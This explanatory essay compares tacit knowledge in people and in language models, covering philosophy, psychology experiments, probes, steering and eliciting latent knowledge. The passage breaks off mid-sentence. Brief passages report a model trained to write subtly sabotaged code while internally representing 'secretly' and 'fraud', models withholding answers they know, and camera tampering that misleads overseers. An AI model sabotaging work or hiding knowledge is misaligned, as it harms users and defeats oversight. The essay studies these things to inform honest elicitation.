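# Knowledge a model uses but cannot articulate, and what that means for eliciting it

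## What does it mean to know something you cannot say?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that guides what someone does but that they do not, or cannot, put into words. Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd at a glance, but if asked how they do it, they usually give a description that fits many strangers as well. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can continue a passage with fixed-width lines and break each line at about the right column. To do that, it has to keep track of how many characters are already on the line, but the count never appears in what it writes.

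Explicit knowledge, the opposite of tacit knowledge, is knowledge put into words, formulas or rules that other people can use. The gap between the two does little harm when a friend cannot describe a face. It matters more with AI systems, because the easiest way to find out what a model knows, or why it did something, is to ask it, and its answer may leave out the information that guided its behaviour. Philosophers described this gap in people decades before anyone could question a machine.

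### Knowing more than one can tell

In *Tacit Knowing*, Michael Polanyi (1962) began from "things that we know but cannot tell" and used cycling as the plainest example. A cyclist may have no idea how they keep their balance, or a completely wrong idea, and still ride perfectly well. Polanyi argued that it would be odd to grant that someone knows how to ride but deny that they know how to coordinate the muscular acts that riding consists of. He concluded that the cyclist knows those acts but cannot say what they are. Something guides the riding that the rider cannot state, even if one objects that nerves and muscles do the coordinating and the cyclist, as a person, knows nothing about it. That objection is mostly about the meaning of the word "know".

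Polanyi's explanation is that a person attending to a whole has to rely on its parts without attending to them. He called awareness of the whole focal and awareness of the parts subsidiary, and held that nobody can have both kinds of awareness of the same thing at once. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball loses the stroke. Someone looking at a face likewise relies on its features to see the person. British police at the time kept a file of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was still only one clue among others. Claus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only from a film of him walking.

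Polanyi accepted that knowledge a person "cannot tell" might later be put into words. Someone who studies a skilled worker's movements can identify some of the acts that make up the skill, which the worker could already perform but not describe. (Polanyi added that such studies are always incomplete, since a learner who has all the fragments must still discover how to combine them.) The psychological experiments he cited suggest that some knowledge is harder to put into words than other knowledge. In one, psychologists flashed nonsense syllables and followed some with an electric shock. People came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked. In a similar experiment, some people noticed what brought on the shocks and avoided them knowingly. In another, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscular twitch too slight to feel. A hint might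 have been enough for the people expecting shocks to report correctly, but it is hard to see what hint would have helped with the twitch. The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into knowledge that stays unsaid for social reasons such as secrecy, knowledge that lies in the workings of a body, and knowledge that belongs to a whole society.

Gilbert Ryle, in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), attacked the assumption that people act intelligently only by first considering some truth or rule. He distinguished knowing *that* something is the case, such as that Turin is in Italy, from knowing *how* to do something. In his example, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, and no further fact would fix this. A player can choose and apply a maxim well or badly, so if applying one well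 always required considering another, nobody could ever make a move.

Ryle also rejected the compromise that a good player without theory knows the maxims "implicitly". He thought the knowledge lies in how the person plays, and that commentators extract the maxims afterwards, much as logicians extracted formulas from arguments that people had long been making without them. Ryle did allow that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. He and Polanyi thus agree that a method can exist, and an outsider may be able to state part of it, even if the performer cannot.

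Some philosophers reject the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes the best-known objection, published by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson in 2001. On their view, knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. This avoids Ryle's regress because people can act on a fact without deliberately contemplating it, as a driver does when braking at a red light. The view has trouble with a learner who watches a swimmer, believes the instructor who says this is a way they could swim too, and would still drown. Defenders answer that the swimmer knows the same fact in a special practical form. Critics find that notion obscure or suspect that it is just know-how under another name.

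The dispute is still going, but it matters fairly little to anyone trying to elicit knowledge by asking, because on both accounts the learner can have the true sentence and lack what the swimmer has. Ryle's chess example is more useful here because it shows that we can't infer skill from someone's ability to recite the maxims, or ignorance from their inability to do so.

### From text to activations and back to words

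A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a long list of numbers. In the usual design, the transformer, these lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists, including those of earlier tokens, and adds the result back in. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from the AI company Anthropic, a token's list encodes little more than which token it is at the first layer, but by the last layer it contains a prediction of the next token. A fixed matrix *W* turns that final list *h* into a score for every token in the vocabulary, *W* × *h*. The program uses the scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

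For each token, a language model computes a list of numbers at each layer, called an activation. Only the model's final output is in words. The steps leading to it are arithmetic, and nothing in the design ensures that the words describe the information in the activations.

Researchers can examine a model's activations directly by training a probe, a small classifier or formula that reads one chosen piece of information from them. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes the common kind of probe as simple linear or logistic regression. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. To find the weights, researchers need many examples where the right answer is already known.

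Line breaking is a good example. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at fixed widths of between 15 and 150 characters, so that they knew the true character count at every token. They then trained a linear probe on activations from just after the first layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. The probe predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985, which means that it accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count. Successive counts lie along a twisting curve that takes about six dimensions to describe, so the researchers warned against concluding from the probe's success that the model stores the count as a distance along a straight line.

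A good probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to intervene. In steering, they add a chosen direction to an activation, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the direction and *α* the strength, and observe how the behaviour changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this tests whether a feature has a causal influence on the output or is merely correlated with it. Gurnee and colleagues made this type of edit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a point where the line held 42 characters. They subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for a different one, which changed where the model broke the line. When they erased the part of the activation that carries the count, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. These results show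 that the model uses the count to decide when to break a line.

A written chain of thought is text that a model writes to itself while it works on a problem. The model produces this text in the same way as any other output and then reads it back in, so it is not a direct record of the processing. The model can also take steps that it doesn't write down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude was given the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and answered 8. The paper reports that a pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer, and that replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Someone who had only the text would have had to guess at that step.

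### Why a question may fail to bring knowledge out

When a model answers a question wrongly, vaguely, or not at all, the first explanation to consider is that it does not know the answer. Until the questioner has ruled this out, there is no point in looking for better ways to ask, because there may be nothing to elicit. The answer alone cannot settle this, since a model can write fluently about things it does not know. Better evidence comes from a task the model could not do without the information, or from a probe together with an edit that changes what the model does. The model's own confidence helps a little. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could estimate whether their answers were likely to be correct, and larger models did this better. It concludes from this and other studies that the relevant knowledge is often present before a model's outputs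 express it reliably. But a confidence estimate is also an output, and it can be wrong for the same reasons as the answer.

A model may fail to state something it knows because of how it was asked. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Claude supplied a suitable one, "unacceptable", and they found no trace of the label "adjective" among the concepts it was ready to put into words. When they asked what part of speech would come next, the label appeared while Claude was still reading the passage, and Claude answered correctly. Failures of this type appear and disappear with changes in the wording or the surrounding task, while the model's competence stays the same. They are also the easiest to test for, since one only has to ask again differently, but repeated failures do not prove that another wording would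 also fail.

Other knowledge may be inaccessible to whatever produces the report, however good the question. The human parallel is the twitch too slight to feel. An outsider would see consistent skill and a consistent failure to describe it. They might also hear a sincere-sounding explanation that does not match the process behind the behaviour, which psychologists call confabulation and which is more misleading than silence. There is reason to expect such inaccessible knowledge in language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that Claude's reports depend on a small set of internal representations, which the study names the J-space, and that much of the model's routine work does not go through it. Some cases may not fit clearly into either category. When Claude wraps text to a given width, no count shows up in the J-space, but Claude can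 say "46" when someone asks for the line's length.

A different obstacle arises when a model uses categories that match no human concept. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems honest and safe, sees the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Rephrasing does not help here, and neither would perfect access to the activations. The model will probably answer with the nearest human word, which is correct in ordinary cases but wrong in unusual ones where the word and the model's category differ. Researchers can face the same problem when they study a model's internals. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with their first probes and later realised that they had been looking for quantities other than the ones the model represents cleanly. Luckily, people have a way to describe one that it does, the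 number of characters since the last line break.

Finally, the model may be able to answer and withhold the answer. In that case, its omissions should depend more on who is asking, or on what will happen as a result, than on how the question is worded. Anthropic examined a model that colleagues had deliberately trained in a way that led it to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary programming requests its output could look unremarkable, while the words "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were active inside it at the start of the response. No one in the example had asked the model a direct question, so this falls a little short of a refusal to tell. It still shows why withholding is the hardest case to diagnose from behaviour. A model that withheld something from everyone, under every wording, would look just like a model that could not reach the information at all.

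### Latent is a different property from tacit

Much of the AI research on this subject is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a capable model to report honestly what it knows, even where nobody can check the answer. Latent knowledge in this sense can be easy to put into words, so "latent" is not a synonym for "tacit". The motivating example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, 2021) is a system that predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that everything looks fine whatever is really happening. The system's prediction then takes into account a fact that is easy to state, that someone tampered with the camera, but that people watching the picture cannot see.

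In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define "latent" by treating a situation as a network of variables that cause one another. For anyone making a decision, the variables that feed directly into that decision are observable, and all the rest are latent. The same variable can therefore be latent for one party and observable for another. In ELK, "latent" means latent for the party asking the questions, which they note the original ELK report left unstated. Astronomers, for example, had worked out Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it in September 1846. The party answering may or may not be able to observe what is latent for the questioner. In another of their examples, a drone and its operator receive the same laser-ranging data.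 The shapes of the surrounding objects are latent for both, but the drone can infer them from the data, while the operator cannot make sense of the points.

A fact is latent if the questioner can't observe it, and knowledge is tacit if the knower can't put it into words. Either can occur without the other. The character count that guides a line break is tacit while the model is wrapping text, but it is not latent, because anyone can count the characters on the page. The tampering with the camera is latent, but the model might be able to say that it happened. A drone that judged distances by cues it could not describe would have both kinds of knowledge, because the distances would be latent for the operator and the cues would be tacit for the drone.

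When a model reports the length of a line, a researcher can count, mark the report right or wrong, and train the model on the result. Friedl and colleagues point out that developers do not observe the true value of a latent variable, so they cannot give feedback that depends directly on it, even if the model could state the answer in plain English.

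## What kinds of tacit knowledge are there, and which can be put into words?

Knowledge can stay unspoken for different reasons. A colleague may be keeping a secret, which a good question might draw out. A cyclist balances too quickly to follow how it happens, so a good question would do little to help the cyclist explain it. Native speakers can tell that a remark is rude without having any rule for rudeness. Polanyi was mostly interested in what such cases have in common, which is that people rely on things they are not attending to. Harry Collins, who has studied scientists at work since the 1970s, sorted tacit knowledge by what keeps people from stating it.

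### Attending from the parts to the whole

In Polanyi's terms, people attend *from* clues *to* the whole that the clues make up. For example, someone exploring a dark cave with a stick attends from the changing pressure in their palm to a rock at the stick's far end. Charles Lowney explains in *Ineffable, Tacit, Explicable and Explicit*, a review of Collins's book on tacit knowledge, that Polanyi found the same structure in depth perception, playing the piano, understanding language and making a scientific discovery.

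On this account, whether a clue is tacit depends on how someone is using it at the time, so a person can describe a clue and later go back to relying on it tacitly. Lowney gives several reasons for Polanyi's view that such descriptions are always incomplete. People stop relying on clues when they look directly at how they rely on them. A clue studied alone no longer functions as it did within the whole, so describing it slightly misrepresents it. People also miss some clues entirely, because a clue separated from its whole is hard to tell from the irrelevant details around it.

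The first two of these grounds apply mainly to the performer. Someone with a camera can study a pianist's fingers while the pianist attends to the music. Missing clues is a problem for observers too, because they have to know what to look for.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Collins set out three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). One of them, relational tacit knowledge, is unspoken "for no deep reason", Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Stephen Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* gives the example of a doctor who is running late and does not notice that a patient is annoyed about the wait. The doctor could have noticed, or the patient could have said so.

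Relational knowledge also includes things that nobody has recognised yet. Any one might come to light, but Collins doubts that all ever will. Until someone states it, relational knowledge feels the same to newcomers as the deeper kinds, and they have to spend time with people who have it, as did the scientists Collins studied who were learning to build a new type of laser. Michael Lynch (2013), in *At the Margins of Tacit Knowledge*, thinks this kind deserves more attention than Collins gives it, because people exploit the unclear line between tacit and explicit in disputes. For instance, a company that does not want to share a method has a motive to say that it can't be written down.

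Somatic tacit knowledge is unspoken because of how human bodies and brains work. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle, and typing is another. Skilled typists slow down if they consciously follow the rules they first learned by. They cannot easily observe their own skill while using it, but a scientist could work out how they find the right keys.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people get it by taking part in it. Lynne Kiesling, in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, quotes an article in which Collins classes balancing on a bicycle as somatic tacit knowledge and riding in traffic as collective. A cyclist in traffic has to judge whether a driver will give way and how much pushing in other people will tolerate, and the right answers may differ between cities.

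Collins thinks that no set of rules captures such judgements, because the right response changes with the social setting. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, illustrate this with a salute and a greeting. A salute is a mimeomorphic action, which a person can reproduce by copying the movement, and such actions are good candidates for a machine. A greeting is polimorphic, meaning that the movement has to change with the context. Anyone who greeted people with exactly the same movement in every situation would sometimes seem to be joking, hostile or mad.

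Collective knowledge may still be learnable through language, even though no rulebook captures it. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that a person can come to understand a practice fully by talking with the people who do it, without ever doing it. By understanding they mean what a person can show in talk, not the ability to do the thing, which conversation alone will not teach. They first relied on Oliver Sacks's description of Madeleine, who was almost totally disabled from birth but completely fluent in speech, though they admit that this is not a reliable source. They then tested whether blind people could pass as sighted in conversation, expecting to find where the idea failed, and were surprised when they didn't. Even so, a learner gets far more from years of talk than a reader would get from the same sentences in a book.

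Most skilled activities draw on all three kinds, so classifying a whole activity under one of them is a mistake. Lowney gave a master craftsman's skill as an example of relational knowledge. Collins objected that although a factory can mechanise much of what a master baker does, judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge.

### Four senses of "explicit"

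To say which kinds people can put into words, Collins first had to decide what making something explicit amounts to. He starts from what he calls strings, which are physical things with patterns on them, such as ink on paper or sound waves in air. A string has no meaning until someone interprets it. Knowledge is explicit, in his sense, if strings can transfer it to some extent in the right circumstances. Lowney lists four ways in which Collins thinks knowledge can become explicit:

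- **Elaboration** means providing a longer string. If a recipe fails because it leaves out a step, the cook can add the step.
- **Transformation** turns one string into another that people can interpret, as when someone translates a secret code into English.
- **Mechanisation** means building a machine that does what the person does.
- **Explanation** means giving a scientific account of the causes and effects involved.

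Collins says that he put this list together "with a lot of sweat and a pick and shovel", and would have preferred a theory that made it obvious why there are four senses and not three or five. The list is still useful because something can fit one sense without fitting another. Elaboration usually gives a learner something to use, while a machine or a scientific explanation may not, even if it succeeds completely.

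Collins calls relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge weak, medium and strong, according to how much each resists becoming explicit (Thornton 2013, *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*). Relational knowledge mostly needs elaboration, and the right question is often enough to prompt it. Somatic knowledge tends to need mechanisation or explanation, which may take years of research. Collins claims only that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". He means that small steps from present knowledge will not make it explicit, although some genius might explain social life tomorrow.

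People who have collective knowledge can still say a good deal about particular cases. Henry and colleagues filmed visits to the doctor and then interviewed the doctors and patients about the recordings. Most of their comments concerned relational knowledge, things they had failed to notice during the visit. One patient, however, said she was satisfied because her doctor was much kinder than the previous one. She had no trouble stating this judgement, though it depends on a sense of what counts as kindness in a doctor. But Henry thinks nobody could write down a general formula that would predict which doctors patients will find kind.

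### What a formula does for a cyclist

Polanyi supplied a formula for balancing on a bicycle, so the example can be worked through in numbers. Suppose that a bicycle and its rider go round a steady curve of radius *r* at speed *v*, leaning into it at an angle *θ* from the vertical. Gravity tends to tip them further over, with a strength proportional to *g* sin *θ*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The turn tends to push them upright, with a strength proportional to (*v*²/*r*) cos *θ*. The lean stays constant when the two are equal, which gives

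*r* = *v*²/(*g* tan *θ*).

This treats the bicycle and rider as one rigid body and ignores the spin of the wheels. Polanyi's version used the angle instead of its tangent, which makes almost no difference for small leans.

At a lean of 5°, tan *θ* is 0.0875 and *g* tan *θ* is about 0.86 m/s². A cyclist riding at 5 m/s therefore needs a curve with a radius of 25/0.86, or about 29 m. At 2.5 m/s, half the speed, the radius is a quarter as large, or about 7 m. If the wheels are a metre apart, the front wheel has to turn by roughly 2° at the higher speed and 8° at the lower one. The formula thus explains how steering keeps a moving bicycle up and why slow riders have to swing the handlebars so much.

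An engineer could also use the formula in a machine that senses lean and speed, computes the radius many times a second, and turns the handlebars to match. The machine would need one more rule, because the formula gives only the curve that keeps the lean constant, and it must turn more tightly than that to come upright. Thornton quotes Collins's remark that no human can ride by the formula but a robot with much faster reactions might, and that this aspect of riding is therefore "not quite so tacit after all".

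A child who memorised the formula for balancing a bicycle would still fall off, because learners don't feel their lean in degrees and can't work out the radius in time. With practice, they learn to connect a feeling of tipping with a movement of the arms, neither of which is in the formula. Collins uses the example of cycling on the Moon to argue that such limits come from human bodies and circumstances. Gravity there is about a sixth as strong and a leaning bicycle topples more slowly, so a rider might have time to follow instructions that are useless on Earth.

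Stephen Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that Polanyi believed he had stated the tacit rules of cycling when they were in fact still tacit. Most riders believe that they start a turn by steering in the direction they want to go. A 1988 study of wet tyre tracks found that, in a quick turn, the front wheel first points briefly the other way. (Steering right for a moment moves the wheels out to the right from under the rider, who then leans left.) The tracks count against the idea that riders unknowingly follow Polanyi's formula, but they do not refute the formula itself, which describes a steady curve once the rider is already leaning, so an observer's formula can be correct about a skill without describing what the skilled person does.

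Gourlay also raises the possibility that riders follow no inner rules. Some movement researchers explain the switch from walking to running as an automatic result of how muscles, bones and nerves work together, with no stored program in control. Balancing may partly work the same way. But Gourlay acknowledges that this approach lacks a clear theory of learning, and that race walkers train themselves to resist the switch. Learning to cycle raises the same difficulty. After a week of practice the learner no longer falls off the same bicycle, so something in the learner has changed, whether or not it should be called a rule.

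### Whose knowledge becomes explicit?

Collins's remark about the robot exposes a problem in his scheme, because it is odd to conclude that a child's knowledge of riding a bicycle becomes less tacit when an engineer in another country builds a machine that can ride one. Thornton calls this "action at a distance" and argues that Collins is describing tasks rather than anyone's knowledge of them. A skilled typist, a beginner and a typing machine may all produce the same page, but the typist has tacit knowledge of where the keys are, the beginner has to look for each one, and on Thornton's view the machine knows nothing. Knowing that typing has been mechanised therefore gives us little idea which of the three we are dealing with. Stephen Turner's *Tacit Knowledge: Between Habit and Presupposition* (2014) adds that a machine's success at a task is no evidence that it works the way a person does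 inside.

One of Henry's examples shows how easily the term "tacit knowledge" can be applied to something that isn't knowledge. He imagines a patient whose rash depends on small changes in body temperature and antibody levels. The patient can't report when the rash began, but a measuring device could detect when it did, and Henry offers this as somatic tacit knowledge made explicit. Yet nothing in the example suggests that the patient knew about the antibodies in any sense. The antibodies acted inside the patient's body without guiding anything the patient did.

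Collins partly concedes the point. In his reply to the reviewers, he says that he wants to analyse knowledge as "stuff" and also holds that only humans know anything, and admits that he has not quite reconciled the two. But he insists that knowledge which later becomes explicit was still tacit beforehand, and that this affected how people had to learn it. Léna Soler and Sjoerd Zwart, writing in the 2013 journal issue *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, suggest that anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicit should say for whom, when, and in which of Collins's four senses. Balancing is then explicit for the engineer, in the sense of explanation, but still tacit for the child. Collins would give up very little by accepting this, and it removes most of Thornton's puzzle.

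### Can a holder state it by showing it?

Stanley and Williamson hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that something is the case. Their view leaves room for somatic knowledge, because a cyclist can know a fact about how to ride without being able to put it into words. The fact is that *this* is a way to ride, and the cyclist may be able to say what "this" is only by getting on and riding. Collins thinks philosophers make such knowledge puzzling by starting with a definition of knowledge modelled on explicit statements, and that the puzzle would disappear if they started from knowing how to do things.

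In their book *Tacit Knowledge* (2013), Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton build their account on the idea that people can articulate tacit knowledge by saying "this" while demonstrating it. In a summary published before the book, Thornton (2012) describes tacit knowledge as practical and dependent on context but still "conceptually structured", and so continuous with the judgements people make in words. A joiner who says "plane it like this" while planing has articulated the knowledge, even though the sentence would be useless in print. This account describes workshop teaching better than the claim that the joiner knows something inexpressible.

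Gascoigne and Thornton's account works less well where the holder has nothing to point to. The people in Polanyi's example who silenced a noise with an imperceptible twitch could hardly have shown anyone how they did it. Gascoigne and Thornton could answer that such a twitch is a trained reflex and was never knowledge. That reply is consistent, but it protects their claim by narrowing what counts as tacit knowledge. Their disagreement with Collins is also smaller than it first appears, since both sides think the learner has to be present. If explicit knowledge must be usable by people who were not there, the joiner's demonstration has not produced any.

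### Is collective knowledge a separate kind?

Lowney doubts that somatic and collective knowledge can be separated as cleanly as Collins suggests. He asks whether the body or the culture determines the right next chord when a jazz musician improvises. A fighter's body may also respond well to a blow it has never met before, which looks more creative than the typing and stone-sorting that Collins groups with bodily skill. Collins answers that such activities contain both kinds of knowledge. A martial artist could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but the group's standards make that the wrong move. This answer is convincing about the bat, but less so about the fighter's response to a new blow, where it seems to Lowney that the body does some of the judging.

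Other critics object to placing knowledge in a society at all. According to Keith Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Collins compares the people in a society to the neurons in a brain, connected so that the whole holds knowledge that individuals draw on like parasites. Taber questions whether a society can hold knowledge. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that Collins mixes claims about what must be so with factual claims about groups. Turner thinks a fully social account, in which people acquire their abilities by dealing with one another, would explain as much without assuming that the group itself knows anything.

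In his reply to reviewers, Collins compares the cause he proposes to Newton's gravity, which nobody could see and which seemed to act mysteriously at a distance, but which had evident consequences. The analogy shows that it can be reasonable to propose a cause without explaining it, but not that Collins's cause is needed, because Turner's account would predict many of the same consequences, such as newcomers making mistakes that no rulebook could have prevented. The two accounts still largely agree on what people can put into words. In both, people learn how to behave in traffic from other people and keep adjusting as customs change.

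The table follows Collins's division and adds the repair that Soler and Zwart proposed, by asking separately about the holder and an observer.

| Kind | Why it is unspoken | Could its holder state it? | Could an observer state it? | How people pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational (an unmentioned step in a recipe) | Secrecy, habit, not realising what the other person lacks, or nobody having noticed it yet | Usually, if willing and asked the right question; not before someone has noticed it | Yes, once they know what to look for | By telling, or by working alongside someone who has it |
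| Somatic (balancing on a bicycle) | The body does it too fast, or out of reach of attention | Rarely more than fragments; sometimes by showing | In principle, as an explanation or a machine, which may not help a learner | By practice, with demonstration and correction |
| Collective (riding in traffic) | The right response depends on a social setting that keeps changing | Particular judgements, yes; a complete set of rules, no | Not completely, as far as Collins can foresee | By taking part in the society, including its conversation |

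## How well do people report the knowledge they use?

Collins's claims about what cyclists and drivers could put into words rest mostly on well-chosen examples. Psychologists have tried to measure the gap between the knowledge people use and what they can say about it. They had people learn a task or make a choice, then compared what the people did with their verbal reports, meaning what they said when asked what they knew or why they acted as they did. The size of the gap depends a good deal on what the psychologists asked and how soon they asked it.

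### Learning a grammar from strings of letters

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber began to study how people learn artificial grammars, which are small sets of rules about which letters may follow which. The rules form a diagram of points connected by arrows, each labeled with a letter, and following the arrows from the entrance to an exit spells out a grammatical string. *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (Perruchet and Pacteau, 1990) describes a version that uses the letters M, R, T, V and X and generates MTTVRX, VXVT and VXM, but not MVRTR.

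Participants study some grammatical strings and then judge whether new strings are grammatical. Most do better than chance, but they seem unable to state the rules. Reber concluded that they had learned the structure of the grammar unconsciously, which he called implicit learning. On that reading, the whole grammar is tacit knowledge that participants acquired in minutes.

However, Reber and his colleagues noted in papers from 1977 and 1978 that participants often mentioned particular pairs of letters as allowed or not allowed. Knowing some pairs is much less than knowing a grammar, but it may be enough to do well on the test. The three grammatical strings above contain nine different pairs (MT, TT, TV, VR, RX, VX, XV, VT and XM). MVRTR has four pairs, and only VR is among those nine, so someone who had studied the three strings could reject MVRTR because most of it looks unfamiliar.

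Suppose a test has 25 grammatical strings, all made of familiar letter pairs, and 25 ungrammatical ones, 15 of which contain an unfamiliar pair. Someone who rejects those 15 and accepts the rest gets 40 out of 50 right, or 80%, but can't state any rules of the grammar when the experimenter asks. This looks like tacit knowledge of a grammar, although the person knew only letter pairs, some of which they could have listed.

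Perruchet and Pacteau tested this idea on French psychology students. They gave 59 of them 20 grammatical strings to study for ten minutes. Another 30 students studied only the pairs of letters that make up those strings, in random order, and so had no chance to learn any longer rule. All of them then judged the same 50 test strings, twice each. The judgements of the two groups did not differ. (The prediction left aside strings with an illegal first or last letter, since earlier studies had already shown that people learn those too.)

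In another experiment, some of the ungrammatical strings contained only legal pairs, but in the wrong places. Students judged these very badly, though still better than chance, so they had learned slightly more than a list of pairs. Perruchet and Pacteau also asked separate groups which pairs they recognised, and used the answers to simulate how people would judge whole strings. The pairs these groups consciously recognised were enough to account for how well others did on the real test.

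### Two tests for calling knowledge unreportable

In 1994 the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St John, who doubted most claims of unconscious learning, turned such worries into two criteria that a test of awareness should meet. Their information criterion requires the experimenter to ask about the information people actually used. If people relied on letter pairs, asking them for the rules of the grammar shows only that they don't know rules they never needed. Their sensitivity criterion requires the question to detect knowledge as well as the performance measure does. In a sorting task, each string reminds people of what they learned, and even hunches count towards their score. If they are instead asked what they noticed, they have to remember the pairs without help and feel sure enough of them to mention them.

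*Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning* (Dienes, Broadbent and Berry, 1991) shows how much the second test matters. Participants' judgements of isolated parts of strings were sufficient to account for how they classified whole strings, but the rules they offered in free report were not. A better prompt brought out much more of what they knew, so that knowledge looks rather like Collins's relational tacit knowledge, which is unspoken only until someone asks the right question.

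But a person who says "yes, I've seen VR" may be going by a feeling of familiarity, which could itself come from unconscious learning. The more a test of awareness resembles the original task, the greater the risk that it measures the tacit knowledge it was meant to exclude. Paul Reber (2013), another researcher on implicit learning, points to the related difficulty that healthy people acquire conscious and unconscious memories of the same material at the same time. And someone who can recognise a pair on sight may still be unable to tell a stranger how to sort the strings, which explicit knowledge would allow. So the critics have a good case that these experiments do not show tacit knowledge of a grammar, but a weaker case that people could have said everything they knew.

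### Running a sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, used tasks in which people had to control a simulated system. In the best known, the participant manages a sugar factory by choosing the size of its workforce each turn, and tries to bring output to a target and hold it there. If *W* is the workforce in hundreds and *P* the output in thousands of tons, the computer calculates

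*P*(now) = 2*W* − *P*(last turn) + *e*,

where *e* is −1, 0 or 1 at random. The participant sees the outputs but not the equation.

Suppose the target is 9 and the last output was 6. If the manager hires 900 workers, the next output is 18 − 6 = 12, leaving aside the random term. If the manager then keeps the same workforce, the next output is 18 − 12 = 6, and the factory continues to swing between 12 and 6. The manager can keep output near the target by choosing a workforce, in hundreds, midway between the last output and the target, here 7 or 8, and readjusting every turn. Few people would guess this strategy from what they know about factories.

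Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them afterwards. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. This is similar to Ryle's chess player, who can recite every maxim and still plays badly. Instruction did improve control when people also had to talk as they worked, although talking without instruction made no difference. Plausibly, the instructions were useful, but people did not apply them until something made them keep the instructions in mind.

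The other half of the result, that skilled people could not answer the questions, has a mundane explanation. Researchers had also found negative correlations, in which better controllers gave worse answers, and some took this as a sign of two opposed ways of learning. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge*, noticed that a good controller reaches the target quickly and stays near it. A good controller therefore sees only a few combinations of workforce and output, while a poor one sees many and can answer more questions about them. In their experiments, good controllers did see fewer combinations, and people who had seen more scored higher on the questionnaire. The questions were therefore partly about things that good controllers had never needed to know, so the questionnaire fails the information criterion. (Dianne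 Berry was an author of both papers.) This explains the negative correlations better than it explains the effect of instruction, which still shows that people can answer correctly without having the skill.

### Reasons for choices

People usually admit when they can't explain a grammar, but when asked why they chose a product or liked a person, they tend to answer readily, and the answer can be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

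In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later named a detergent, among other things. The pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they said they chose Tide because it was the best-known detergent or because their mother used it. When asked whether the pairs had affected their answers, about a third said they probably had. This was not good evidence of insight, because for some words nobody credited the pair, and for others the number of people who credited it was more than twice the number it had probably influenced.

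People also reported influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson had students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had made the scene more moving.

Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people answer such questions by asking themselves what would plausibly cause a choice or feeling of that kind. An outsider could do the same, and an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows compared people's accounts of their own judgments with outsiders' guesses. Women read a file about a job applicant and rated her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, to calculate how much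 each one changed the ratings. The women then estimated how much each detail had affected their own ratings. Other people, who had seen no file, guessed how each detail would affect theirs.

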